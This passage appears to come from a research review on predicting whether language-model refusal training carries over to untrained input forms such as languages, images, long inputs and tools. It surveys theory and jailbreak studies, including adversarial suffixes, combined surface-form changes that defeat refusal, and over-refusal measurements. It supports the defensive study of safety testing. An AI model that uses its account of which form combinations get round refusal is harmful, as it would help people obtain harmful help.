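A theory of coverage should predict whether refusal will hold for a form of input that training omitted, before anyone tests the model on harmful requests in that form. Developers need such predictions to choose training data, whereas measurements of a model's internal activity can help them repair a form in which refusal has already failed. Suppose the training data contain English and French chat messages, and the developer is considering adding Zulu, photographs and tool use. A useful theory might predict that refusal will fail in Zulu but hold for photographs. Even a reliable ranking of the three by how likely refusal is to fail would help. A proof that refusal will fail for some unspecified form would not help, because refusal could still hold for all three.

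Mismatched generalization does not meet this requirement, because refusal often carries over to forms of input that safety training left out. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, it carried over to most of the held-out languages.

### Rules that fit the same examples

Training examples alone cannot determine whether a model will refuse harmful requests in forms the training did not cover. Suppose requests come in ten forms, and a rule specifies, for each form, whether to refuse harmful requests or help with them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rules. Training on refusals in short English chat eliminates the half that help in that form, which leaves 512. For each of the other nine forms, exactly half of those 512 rules refuse. Adding a second form to the training leaves 256 rules, which are still evenly split on each of the remaining eight forms.

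Any transfer must therefore come from the learner's bias toward some of these rules. This bias can be strong. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiment, training on English refusals alone transferred well to other European languages. A theory of coverage therefore has to describe the pretrained model and the training method as well as the list of forms.

Statisticians call this problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Those models may behave very differently on other data. To detect the problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of a model that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, and compared them on specially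 designed inputs. The copies behaved differently in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. One of the tests they recommend, called a contrastive evaluation, is a matched comparison.

Underspecification differs from cases where an unwanted cue improves performance on the training data. In one example, a system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks doctors drew around suspicious lesions. Length could be a similar cue in refusal training if the harmful examples were usually shorter than the harmless ones.

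If copies of a model differ at random in which untrained forms they refuse, a theory based on the data and the training method could not predict the failures of a particular copy. If every copy fails on the same forms, such a theory might be able to. Few refusal experiments are designed to distinguish these cases. Nawal and colleagues, for instance, trained each of their models with a single seed.

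### A ceiling on errors in a new form

A classic guarantee about moving from one kind of data to another comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to refuse. Let *H* be the class of rules that a model could learn, *S* the old form and *T* the new one. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, every rule *h* in the class satisfies

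$$\varepsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

Here ε is the rate of wrong decisions, including both harmful help and over-refusal. The middle term is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree in one form and how often they disagree in the other. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error across both forms that any single rule in the class can achieve.

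Suppose that a model makes wrong decisions on 1 percent of English requests, that the middle term for English and Welsh is 30 percent, and that the best joint rule errs on 1 percent of requests in each language, so λ is 2 percent. The model and the best joint rule can disagree on at most 2 percent of English requests, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. In Welsh they can disagree on at most 30 points more, or 32 percent. The best joint rule is itself wrong on 1 percent of Welsh requests, so the model can be wrong on at most 33 percent:

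$$1\% + 30\% + 2\% = 33\%$$

This is an upper bound and doesn't predict the actual error rate. A model could err on 1 percent or 33 percent of Welsh requests and still satisfy it.

For a language model, 30 percent is also far too low. One rule might refuse harmful requests in both languages, while another does the same in English but makes the opposite decision on every Welsh request. The two rules agree on every English request and disagree on every Welsh one, so the middle term is 100 percent and the ceiling is 103 percent, which rules out no error rate. Any model that can tell Welsh from English and base its decision on the difference could in principle learn either rule.

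Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a simpler version of the divergence by training a classifier to tell the two forms apart. If it mistakes a share *e* of each form for the other, half the divergence is 1 − 2*e*. A classifier that is wrong 10 percent of the time gives 80 percent, and a perfect one gives 100. The divergence in the main formula is at least as large whenever the class includes the rule of never refusing. A classifier can easily tell a photograph from typed text, or one language from another, so the ceiling is uninformative for many of the surface features that matter here. The ceiling also doesn't fall as models improve, because a more capable model can usually represent more rules. Real failure rates in held-out languages can be far below it.

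A narrower class of rules can make the guarantee informative again. In the earlier invented example, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, the model refuses anything above 2, and every score drops by 2 in another language. If half of the requests are harmful and the class contains only rules that refuse above some threshold, the three terms are about 2.3, 34.2 and 16.0 percent. They add up to a ceiling of about 52 percent on the error rate in the other language. The true error rate there is 25 percent, because the model helps with half of the harmful requests and refuses almost no harmless ones.

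That ceiling is loose but informative. But it holds only if refusal depends on a single score, and the experiments with tools suggest that refusal often depends on more than that. The ceiling is also hard to use in practice, because calculating λ requires requests in the new form that are labeled as harmful or harmless. A developer who has those can send them to the model and count the failures.

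The same theory is more useful to a developer who has a few labeled examples in the new form and wants to combine them with many in the old one. If training gives the new form's examples a weight α and the old form's examples the rest, the error that training minimizes can differ from the error in the new form by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\Big(\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda\Big)$$

In the Welsh example, raising the weight on Welsh from zero to one half lowers the largest possible difference from 32 points to 16. Putting more weight on a small sample also makes the result depend more on chance, so the best weight depends on both the divergence and the amount of data in each form.

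### Averaging over equivalent forms

Developers of image classifiers have long added altered copies of pictures to the training data, since a cat is still a cat after a small rotation. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, worked out when this helps. They assume the changes form a group, which means that the set includes making no change, any two changes in succession amount to a change in the set, and each change can be exactly undone by a change in the set. Quarter turns of a picture are an example, because four of them return it to its starting position.

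Training on all the altered copies replaces the loss on one input *x* by its average over the set of equivalent inputs. For a group of *m* changes,

$$\bar L(\theta,x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}L(\theta,g_jx)$$

Suppose a model's loss on a photographed request is 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.4 at the four angles. The average over all four is 0.5, whichever angle the photographer chose. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) describes the gain as a reduction in variance. The variance of the estimated loss comes partly from differences between equivalent inputs and partly from differences between sets of equivalent inputs. Averaging removes the first part, so a developer can learn as much from fewer requests.

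Many changes of form do not make up a group, as a check of whether each can be undone exactly makes clear.

| Change of form | Exactly reversible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a picture by 90 degrees | Yes | Three more quarter turns restore it |
| Replacing each letter by a different symbol | Yes | The opposite replacement restores it |
| Translation | No | Several English words can share one translation |
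| Paraphrase | No | Many wordings can lead to the same paraphrase |
| Adding filler text | No | A request with no filler has none to remove |

The theory also requires altered data to have the same distribution as the original data. Translation would fail this condition even if it were perfectly reversible, because people who write in Javanese do not ask the same questions in the same proportions as people who write in English. For example, the locally written requests in *TukaBench* exposed failures that translated requests missed.

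When the condition holds only roughly, Chen, Dobriban and Lee find that averaging still lowers the variance but adds a bias that depends on how far the altered data are from the original, so augmentation "may not always be beneficial". In refusal training, for example, if a translation lost the harm in a request, the model would be trained to refuse a harmless question, which would encourage over-refusal. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) also starts from groups, although its results can be extended to other changes.

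Neither version of the theory predicts what happens in a form outside the set. Even within the set, a low average failure rate does not guarantee safety in every form. A model that never fails in nine forms but fails half the time in a tenth has an average failure rate of only 5 percent.

### When the developer can list the forms

Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, avoid both the averages and the groups. They assume a known list of changes that leave the correct decision the same, and look for the rule with the lowest error in its worst form. With *m* requests *x*, correct decisions *y* and a list 𝒯 of changes, the rule is

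$$\hat h=\arg\min_{h\in H}\ \max_{T\in\mathcal T}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb 1\big[h(T(x_i))\neq y_i\big]$$

With enough requests, the rule's worst error over the whole list is very likely to be within a small margin ε of the best that any rule in the class could achieve. For a list of *k* forms, the number of requests needed grows roughly as

$$m\ \sim\ \frac{V+\log k+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

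where *V* measures the complexity of the class of rules and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Going from 10 forms to 1,000 only triples log *k*. If the developer instead had to collect separate requests for each form, the number would grow in proportion to *k*. The saving comes from reusing each request in every form, so it reduces the number of original requests and not the amount of converted text. It gives developers a reason to convert existing requests where conversion is reliable, but they still have to know every form and produce examples in it.

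An endless list is harder to cover. Montasser and colleagues give an example with numbers on a line that also applies to input length. Suppose that a model should refuse a harmful request at any length, and that the training examples go up to 32,000 tokens. The rule "refuse up to 32,000 tokens" fits all of these examples but fails at every greater length. Ordinary training looks only for a rule that fits the examples, so it could return this one. Huang and colleagues' training on long inputs showed that real models do not have to learn this rule, but the theory cannot explain why the gains extended to greater lengths much better in one of their models than in the other.

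The worst-case method can also fail when no rule does well on one of the forms. In another example, one rule errs 1 percent of the time in two forms and 49 percent of the time in a third, while a second rule errs 49 percent of the time in all three. Both have the same worst error, so the method may choose the second. An encoding that a model cannot read could have this effect in refusal training. Montasser and colleagues therefore propose seeking low error in as many forms as possible. The training errors then show which forms the model has mastered, but only for forms on the list.

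### Learning what to ignore from a few settings

A developer would do better with a method that uses a few settings to identify unreliable cues, then ignores those cues everywhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes one. It looks for input features for which the same final classifier is best in every training setting. Suppose harmful requests tend to be short in chat but long in tasks with tools. No single rule based on length is best in both settings, so the method should discard length as a cue.

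Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many settings this takes. In their model, some features have the same relation to the correct decision everywhere, while the relation of *d* other features varies from setting to setting. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features and *E* is the number of training settings, then

$$E>d\ \Rightarrow\ \text{only stable features are used},\qquad E\le d\ \Rightarrow\ \text{unstable features are used too}$$

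With four unstable features, five suitably different training settings would be enough to cover every value those features could take, including values absent from training. But a surface feature such as language probably corresponds to a great many features in this sense, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect unstable features to far outnumber training settings in complex data.

Their result for nonlinear mixtures, which match language models more closely, is much less favorable. They prove that a classifier can nearly satisfy the method's criterion and behave almost exactly like the ideal classifier in training, yet rely on unstable features in any setting far enough from the training ones. Ruling this out requires training settings that cover nearly all the possible ones, so the developer again has to sample almost everything. The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training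 would find it.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that a linear version of invariant risk minimization can miss the truly stable rule even with infinitely many training settings. In practice, the method can do much better than its guarantees. *Invariant Risk Minimization* calls its theorem pessimistic because it requires a number of settings that grows with the number of parameters, while two settings were often enough in the paper's experiments. Refusal training also transfers to new languages far better than a worst-case analysis would suggest, so a theory of what models usually learn is still needed.

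### Proofs that some input succeeds

Some researchers have tried to prove that no safety training can stop every harmful request. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) divides a request into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, which is the wording around it. The paper assumes that the concept determines which answers are possible and that the query affects only how likely each answer is. Changing only the query is close to changing a request's form.

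They count a model as unsafe on a request if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a small threshold. Their theorem needs two further assumptions. Safety training must make harmful answers less likely without making them impossible, and a person must be able to find queries that move the model's answer probabilities a distance ε toward the unsafe region. The chance that some query then succeeds is at least

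$$1-\gamma_s\big(1-\Phi(a_\varepsilon)\big),\qquad a_\varepsilon=a+\sqrt{n-1}\;\varepsilon$$

Here *n* is the number of possible answers, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The number *a* is larger when more of the possible answers are harmful, and γ measures how strongly training has concentrated models in the safest region. The chance is for a model drawn at random from those the training could produce.

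Suppose that *n* is 101, *a* is 0 and ε is 0.2, so that the second formula gives 2 and Φ is 97.7 percent. The chance of success is then at least 97.7 percent if γ is 1, and at least 77 percent if γ is 10. If γ is 50, the formula gives a negative number, which is no guarantee. The theorem therefore does not guarantee success against strong enough safety training, and it is an open question whether real training is that strong.

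The result also depends heavily on the assumption about ε. A theory of coverage should determine whether translating a request into Welsh moves the answers toward harm, and how far. Su and colleagues instead assume this movement and prove what follows from it. They also acknowledge that their framework may not fully account for conversations with several turns.

Their practical proposal does not require examples of each way to disguise a harmful request. Training by reward normally keeps a model close to a reference copy of itself, which can preserve harmful answers. For harmful requests only, they instead kept the model close to the reference copy's answers to the same request preceded by a safety reminder. On one benchmark, the average success rate of direct requests and ten kinds of disguised ones fell from 42.0 to 37.0 percent, a modest gain.

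Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, similarly argue that training which only changes the probabilities of answers, combined with a filter of limited computing power, can leave some harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers they measured leveled off above zero, although they identified harm by keywords.

### Changes that affect refusal but not perceived harm

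Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, study very small changes to the numbers that represent a request inside a model. In an ideal model, such a change would affect refusal only if it affected how harmful the model takes the request to be. Chen, Liu and Cao call any other change that affects refusal a *refusal-escape direction*:

$$R_Y(X)=P_{\,U(X)^{\perp}}\big(J(X)^{*}\,Y\big)$$

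*X* is the input, and *Y* is a direction in the model's final internal activity that leads from refusing to answering. *J*\**Y* is the change to the input that most increases the tendency to answer. *U* contains the changes that affect perceived harm, and *P* removes the part of *J*\**Y* that lies in *U*.

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents perceived harm and the second represents everything else about the request. If *J*\**Y* is (−3, 1), the model becomes less willing to answer as perceived harm rises, but more willing as the second coordinate rises. Removing the first component leaves (0, 1), which is a refusal-escape direction. For an ideal model, *J*\**Y* would be (−3, 0), so removing the first component would leave zero.

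Chen, Liu and Cao prove that these directions are an exact sum of contributions from each kind of network component. One contribution comes from the final layer, where the decision to refuse may depend partly on something other than perceived harm. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

Their main theorem concerns the cost of eliminating the directions completely. It assumes that the relevant functions in the network are *analytic*, which means that their values in one small region determine their values throughout a connected region. Let *A* be the combined effect of the network's main adjustable parts. Removing every refusal-escape direction requires *A* to equal some function *F* on harmful inputs, while keeping the intended answers requires it to equal another function *G* on harmless ones. Then

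$$A=F\ \text{on harmful inputs},\quad A=G\ \text{on harmless inputs}\quad\Rightarrow\quad F=G\ \text{everywhere}$$

If *F* and *G* differ anywhere in the region, no choice of parameters can meet both requirements. Perfect safety in this sense would therefore require giving up some usefulness.

The word "exactly" limits what the theorem implies. An analytic function can come extremely close to two different targets in two regions. For example, 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁵⁰ˣ) is analytic, yet it is below 0.0001 when *x* is −0.2 and above 0.9999 when *x* is 0.2. A developer needs refusal to be reliable, not mathematically perfect, and the theorem gives no minimum size for the remaining weakness.

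In experiments on five open models, refusal-escape directions appeared when the researchers added blank positions to harmful inputs. But their definition of perceived harm made these directions zero before the addition and counted any influence from the new positions as an escape. The result doesn't show that longer inputs are riskier than translated or photographed ones.

Both theorems are about whether a weakness exists somewhere. With *H* for the harmful compliance rate in form *f*, a developer has to keep two claims apart:

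$$\text{there is some } f \text{ with } H_f>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{\text{Welsh}}>0$$

The first matters when determined people search for a weak point, because it means a finite list of training forms cannot give complete protection. It has little bearing on whether to buy Welsh data, because a model could refuse reliably in every language and medium people ordinarily use and still fail on a string of symbols nobody would type by accident.

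### Predictions made before testing

A few results do yield predictions. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied one narrow feature, the length of a machine-generated string at the end of a harmful request. They proved an upper limit on the error of a much simplified model trained to resist such strings. Apart from terms that do not depend on the lengths, the limit grows with

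$$\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}=\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}$$

where *M* is the length in training or testing. Doubling the training length therefore allows test strings to be four times as long for the same limit. The proof is for a one-layer linear network that fits straight-line relationships, so its application to language models is an analogy that needs testing.

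Fu, Ding and colleagues tested it on five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, using training strings of 5 to 50 tokens and test strings of 5 to 120. When the same method produced the training and test strings, the correlation between the ratio in parentheses and the success rate was above 0.7 in every model. This supports the general idea that training on short examples can protect against longer ones. It is weaker evidence for the square root, because any law in which longer test strings are harder to resist and longer training strings help would also produce a positive correlation.

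The prediction did not extend reliably to strings from other methods. For Llama-3-8B, the four correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.26, partly because training had cut two of the methods' success rates almost to zero, which left little to predict. A law that works for one feature can also be uninformative about another. Training still helped against a method that does not rely on added strings, but the length of the training strings hardly mattered. In Qwen2.5-7B, that method's success rate fell from 71 percent to 25 percent after training on 20-token strings and to 26 percent after training on 50-token strings.

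A broader prediction might come from the similarity between requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses an approximation in which training a model to refuse request *x* changes its tendency to refuse another request *x*′ roughly in proportion to a similarity *K* between them:

$$\Delta\log p(\text{refusal}\mid x')\ \propto\ K(x',x)$$

The paper uses this to explain over-refusal. Early in fine-tuning, a small Qwen model began refusing harmless prompts as well as toxic ones, because a prompt that only looks toxic resembles the toxic ones in the training data.

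The same calculation could apply to surface forms such as language. A developer could measure how similar harmful and harmless Zulu requests each are to the English training examples. If the similarities were 0.6 for harmful requests and 0.1 for harmless ones, English training should increase refusal of harmful Zulu requests much more than harmless ones. If they were 0.6 and 0.5, it would mostly make the model refuse more requests of both kinds. The fairest comparison would use pairs of requests that share a topic and differ only in intent, like those *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses to define the boundary of refusal.

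The approximation describes small steps, and similarities can change over a long training run. Simple measures of separation inside models have also predicted refusal with mixed success. So far, statistical predictions for a held-out language have done more to rank requests within that language than to forecast its failure rate. The data from *How I Aligned Your Model* would allow a harder test. Researchers could calculate the similarities for its 16 held-out languages before training and check whether Zulu and Hausa, where refusal transferred least in Apertus, stand out from the other 14.

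## Choosing which forms to sample

A developer has to divide a limited budget among forms without knowing in which ones refusal will fail, since no theory yet identifies them. Forms also combine. For example, a user can send a photographed question in Zulu to a model that has tools.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a developer considers six surface features and chooses four values for each.

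| Feature | Ordinary value | Unusual values |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | French, Welsh, Zulu |
| Grammar | Command | Question, conditional, past tense |
| Length | Short | 1,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens |
| Turns | One | Two, four, eight |
| Medium | Typed | Printed in an image, handwritten, spoken |
| Tools | None | Visible, named in the request, required by the system prompt |

Six features with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. The simplest plan changes one feature at a time, which takes 1 + 6 × 3 = 19 cases, but none of these cases combines two unusual values, such as handwriting and Zulu. There are 15 pairs of features, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of unusual values, so the plan leaves 135 pairs of unusual values untested.

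Software testers cover such pairs with a *covering array*, a set of cases in which every pair of values appears at least once. Four cases are enough for three features with two values each:

| Case | Language | Medium | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Typed | None |
| 2 | English | Handwritten | Visible |
| 3 | Zulu | Typed | Visible |
| 4 | Zulu | Handwritten | None |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. Changing one feature at a time also takes four cases but misses three of the pairs. The array still leaves out half of the eight combinations, such as handwritten Zulu with tools visible.

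The six-feature design needs at least 16 cases, because any two features have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values and each case contains only one of them. Sixteen cases are enough for five features, but *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives 19 as the exact minimum for six. Covering every pair therefore takes no more cases than changing one feature at a time, which also takes 19.

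The drawback is that failures are harder to interpret. If a model fails in a case with five unusual values, any one of them or some combination could be the cause. A value the model can't read also prevents the case from testing the other values. For example, if the model can't read the handwriting in a Zulu message, the case doesn't show how it treats Zulu. A sensible order is to check first that the model understands each value alone, then run the array, and then change the failed cases one feature at a time to find the cause.

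### Failures that need several features

Covering pairs is enough only if failures come from one or two features. The evidence for this comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes NIST studies from 1999 to 2004 which found that one or two factors caused most failures and that no failure involved more than six factors. In a web server, single values caused about 40 percent of failures and pairs another 30 percent, while three or fewer factors accounted for almost 90 percent, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*.

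NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. In the example here, four-way coverage takes at least 4⁴ = 256 cases, and six-way coverage takes all 4,096. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing language model applications, uses a four-way design as a baseline in its safety tests because covering every combination is infeasible.

Language models may not follow the software pattern, because small effects can add up. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a harmful request scores 4 and the model refuses anything above 2. If Zulu and handwriting each lower the score by 1.2, the model refuses the request in either form alone (2.8) but answers a handwritten request in Zulu (1.6). If six changes each lower the score by 0.35, the model refuses with any five of them (2.25) and answers only with all six (1.9). A covering array may catch such failures,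 since its cases contain four or five unusual values on average, but it isn't guaranteed to.

*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how much testing one change at a time misses, though it looked at wrong answers to questions about images, not refusal. Wan and Wang gave four open models 1,500 questions with five kinds of image damage and five kinds of typing or formatting error, each at four strengths. Of the questions Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly both unaltered and with each of the 40 single changes, it got 28.7 percent wrong with at least one of the 400 combinations of an image change and a text change. For Qwen3-VL, the figure was 25.8 percent.

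Each question had 400 chances to fail, and only about 0.5 percent of the combined tests failed. About 90 percent of those failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran the tests, so chance does not explain them. The failures were also concentrated in certain questions. Qwen2.5-VL's failures affected 28.7 percent of its questions, but would have affected about 87 percent if they had occurred independently at the same rate per test.

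*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, April 2026) reported that combined changes to a harmful request's presentation succeeded against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in five of seven harm categories, compared with one of seven for a single change. Seven categories are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the result suggests that developers should not treat features separately. A developer who trains and tests on each feature alone could see reliable refusal every time and still release a model that fails when two features change together.

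### Where to spend the next test

A covering array treats all pairs as equally important. Wan and Wang compared it with other ways to choose 25 tests per question. Among the questions with a combined failure, they measured the percentage that each method found.

| Order of tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43 | 44 |
| Covering array for pairs | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest changes first | 65 | 68 |
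| Combinations that other models had failed most | 80 | 80 |

The array did better than random choice but worse than the simple rule of testing the strongest changes first, because the failures clustered at particular combinations of all four factors (the two kinds of change and their strengths). That rule works for length or the number of turns, but languages and media have no obvious order of strength.

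Results from other models were the best guide to which forms to sample. A developer who has already tested earlier models can reuse those results with little extra work, but collecting them from scratch would have taken at least 327,000 model calls. They may also be a weaker guide to refusal, since no single rewording was worst for all five models in the test of 370 requests, and some Grok models were least safe in English.

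A developer can also adjust the plan as results come in. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, replayed 824 recorded trials of an airline assistant on 70 tasks, weighting failures by how serious they would be. With 50 trials, their adaptive method found 86 percent of the weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found, while spreading the trials evenly found 25 percent. A simpler rule, which mostly chose the task with the highest product of seriousness and observed failure rate, reached 82 percent.

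These scores count repeated failures on the same task, but a developer learns little from a tenth failure in Zulu after seeing the first nine. An adaptive search also overstates how often a model fails, because it repeatedly samples the kinds of input where the model is weak. The developer should therefore reserve part of the budget for a sample fixed in advance, and use only that part to estimate failure rates.

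### Leaving whole forms out of training

To estimate how a model will treat a new form, a developer can rotate through the known forms as Miao and colleagues did with five languages, leaving each one out of refusal training in turn and testing the model on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe this procedure for image classifiers, where it is a way to choose between training recipes. With *k* forms, the estimated harmful compliance rate in a new form is

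$$\hat H_{\text{new}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}H_i^{(-i)}$$

where each term is the rate in form *i* after training on all the others. Rotation matters because the result can depend heavily on which form is missing, as *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) notes. The developer also has to measure over-refusal in the missing form.

Testing on prompts from the same datasets used for training can greatly overstate how well a classifier will perform on new datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts from the internal activity of four language models, using 18 datasets. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUC was at least 0.996 for every model, but it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points when Fomin held out whole datasets in turn. The classifiers could partly rely on clues to a prompt's source dataset, much as refusal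 could come to depend on a prompt being in English.

The average hides how bad a new form could be. If the new form is like a random draw from the same pool as the *k* forms already tested, its chance of being worse than all of them is about

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

In Miao and colleagues' rotation, Bengali had the worst result of the five languages, with 7.3 percent harmful compliance. A sixth language chosen in the same way would have about a one-in-six chance of doing worse. Testing 19 languages would lower the chance that the next one does worse to one in 20. Testing thousands more requests in the same five languages would make each rate more precise but would not lower that chance.

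All of this depends on the new form resembling the old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz formalize this as an assumption that the training and test settings come from a common distribution of settings. Results from twenty held-out languages can support an estimate for a twenty-first, but they provide little evidence about photographs or tool calls. A form that nobody has thought of is especially unlikely to be a random draw from the known forms. In the test of 370 reworded requests, testing one form revealed 53 percent of the known failures and testing three revealed 85 percent, but Zhou and colleagues warn in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* that their five forms are not a sample from any defined population.

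A developer can make the test harder by leaving out a whole feature, such as every example with tools, instead of one value. This is closer to encountering a new kind of input. But six features allow only six such tests, so even under the favorable assumption, the chance that the next feature is worse than all six is about one in seven.

Rotation also takes one training run per held-out form, or 20 runs for 20 forms. Leaving out four at a time would reduce this to five runs, but each model would then learn from 16 forms instead of 19 and might transfer less well. If the developer keeps changing the recipe until the held-out results look good, those forms have in effect become part of the training, so the developer should reserve a few others for a final test.

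### What another form is worth

The same runs help decide which examples to buy. Let *n* be the number of harmful requests that users send in form *f* each month. The examples in that form prevent about

$$n_f\big(H_f^{(-f)}-H_f^{(\text{all})}\big)$$

harmful answers, where the first rate is from the model trained without the form and the second is from the model trained on everything. Suppose 200 harmful requests a month arrive in Zulu, and adding Zulu examples lowers harmful compliance from 10 to 2 percent. They prevent 16 harmful answers. If 5,000 harmful requests arrive with tools visible, and tool examples lower the rate from 6 to 3 percent, they prevent 150. The tool examples are worth more even though refusal is weaker in Zulu.

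However, current traffic is an imperfect guide to which forms to sample, because people who want harmful help may switch to whichever form works. Harm done through a tool can also be worse than harmful text. The developer then has to weigh the benefit of covering a form against the work of writing, checking and testing the examples, and against any increase in over-refusal.

Adding a feature to a covering array requires few extra cases. Going from six features to seven, with four values each, raises the minimum only from 19 cases to 21, while the number of possible combinations grows from 4,096 to 16,384. Adding values to a feature requires many more cases, and NIST advises keeping them below about 10 per feature. Covering every pairing of 60 languages with four media, for example, takes at least 240 cases. Since refusal often transfers between languages, a developer could group languages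 by how well the model understands them and sample a few from each group.

### A harmless twin for every harmful form

Suppose the training data contain harmful and harmless requests in English but only harmful ones in Zulu. Two rules fit these examples equally well: "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests and anything in Zulu". Only a harmless Zulu request can separate them, because a model following either rule would answer every harmless English request. The Zulu request works best when it closely matches a harmful one in topic and style, so that the model can't use those as cues instead.

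*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested this idea on content and wording. For instance, a request to fake a customer testimonial also contains the harmless aim of making a video, and training can link that aim with refusal. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request, then compared training with 248 of these matched harmless examples against training with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca. The table gives percentages for an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B.

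| Training method and harmless examples | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests refused (JailbreakBench) | Mathematics problems refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.7 | 10 | 0 |
| Demonstrations, 22,000 general | 1.4 | 96 | 95.8 |
| Demonstrations, 248 matched | 8.0 | 56 | 1.0 |
| Reward, 22,000 general | 8.2 | 67 | 0 |
| Reward, 248 matched | 25.3 | 18 | 0 |

The matched examples controlled over-refusal far better with about a ninetieth of the data. The comparison using demonstrations may exaggerate this advantage, because a model refusing 96 percent of school mathematics problems suggests a badly balanced training recipe. In the reward runs, which did not have this problem with mathematics, the matched examples still cut refusals on JailbreakBench from 67 to 18 percent.

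The matched examples did not eliminate over-refusal. The paper's tables show that it rose from 10 to 56 percent on JailbreakBench after training on demonstrations, although the text describes the rates after this training as below those of the untrained model. The matched examples also made the model somewhat less safe, especially in the reward runs, where the share of harmful requests not refused rose from 8.2 to 25.3 percent.

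The twins had to match the originals closely. When the researchers reworded the twins in a way that could remove one detail of the original from each, refusals on a set of everyday requests rose from 21 to 55 percent, almost the 57 percent with Alpaca.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) found the same problem with a style of request. Training two small Llama models to refuse harmful prompts written in the elaborate style of jailbreaks raised their refusal of harmless prompts in that style from 14–22 percent to 74–94 percent. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts in that style to the training lowered this to 30–72 percent, but compliance with harmful prompts on the main test rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. The added prompts shared only the style of the harmful ones, so harmless prompts that matched them more closely might have helped more.

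Neither experiment tested twins in a new language or medium, but the reasoning about the two rules applies to those cases too. Over-refusal rose in the past-tense study, whose training data included no harmless twins.

Twins double the six-feature design from 19 cases to 38. If each case needed 400 examples, about as many as repaired the past-tense gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the total would be 15,200. That is about a sixth of the 89,642 safety examples in the first stage of Olmo 3's fine-tuning, so a large developer could cover every pair.
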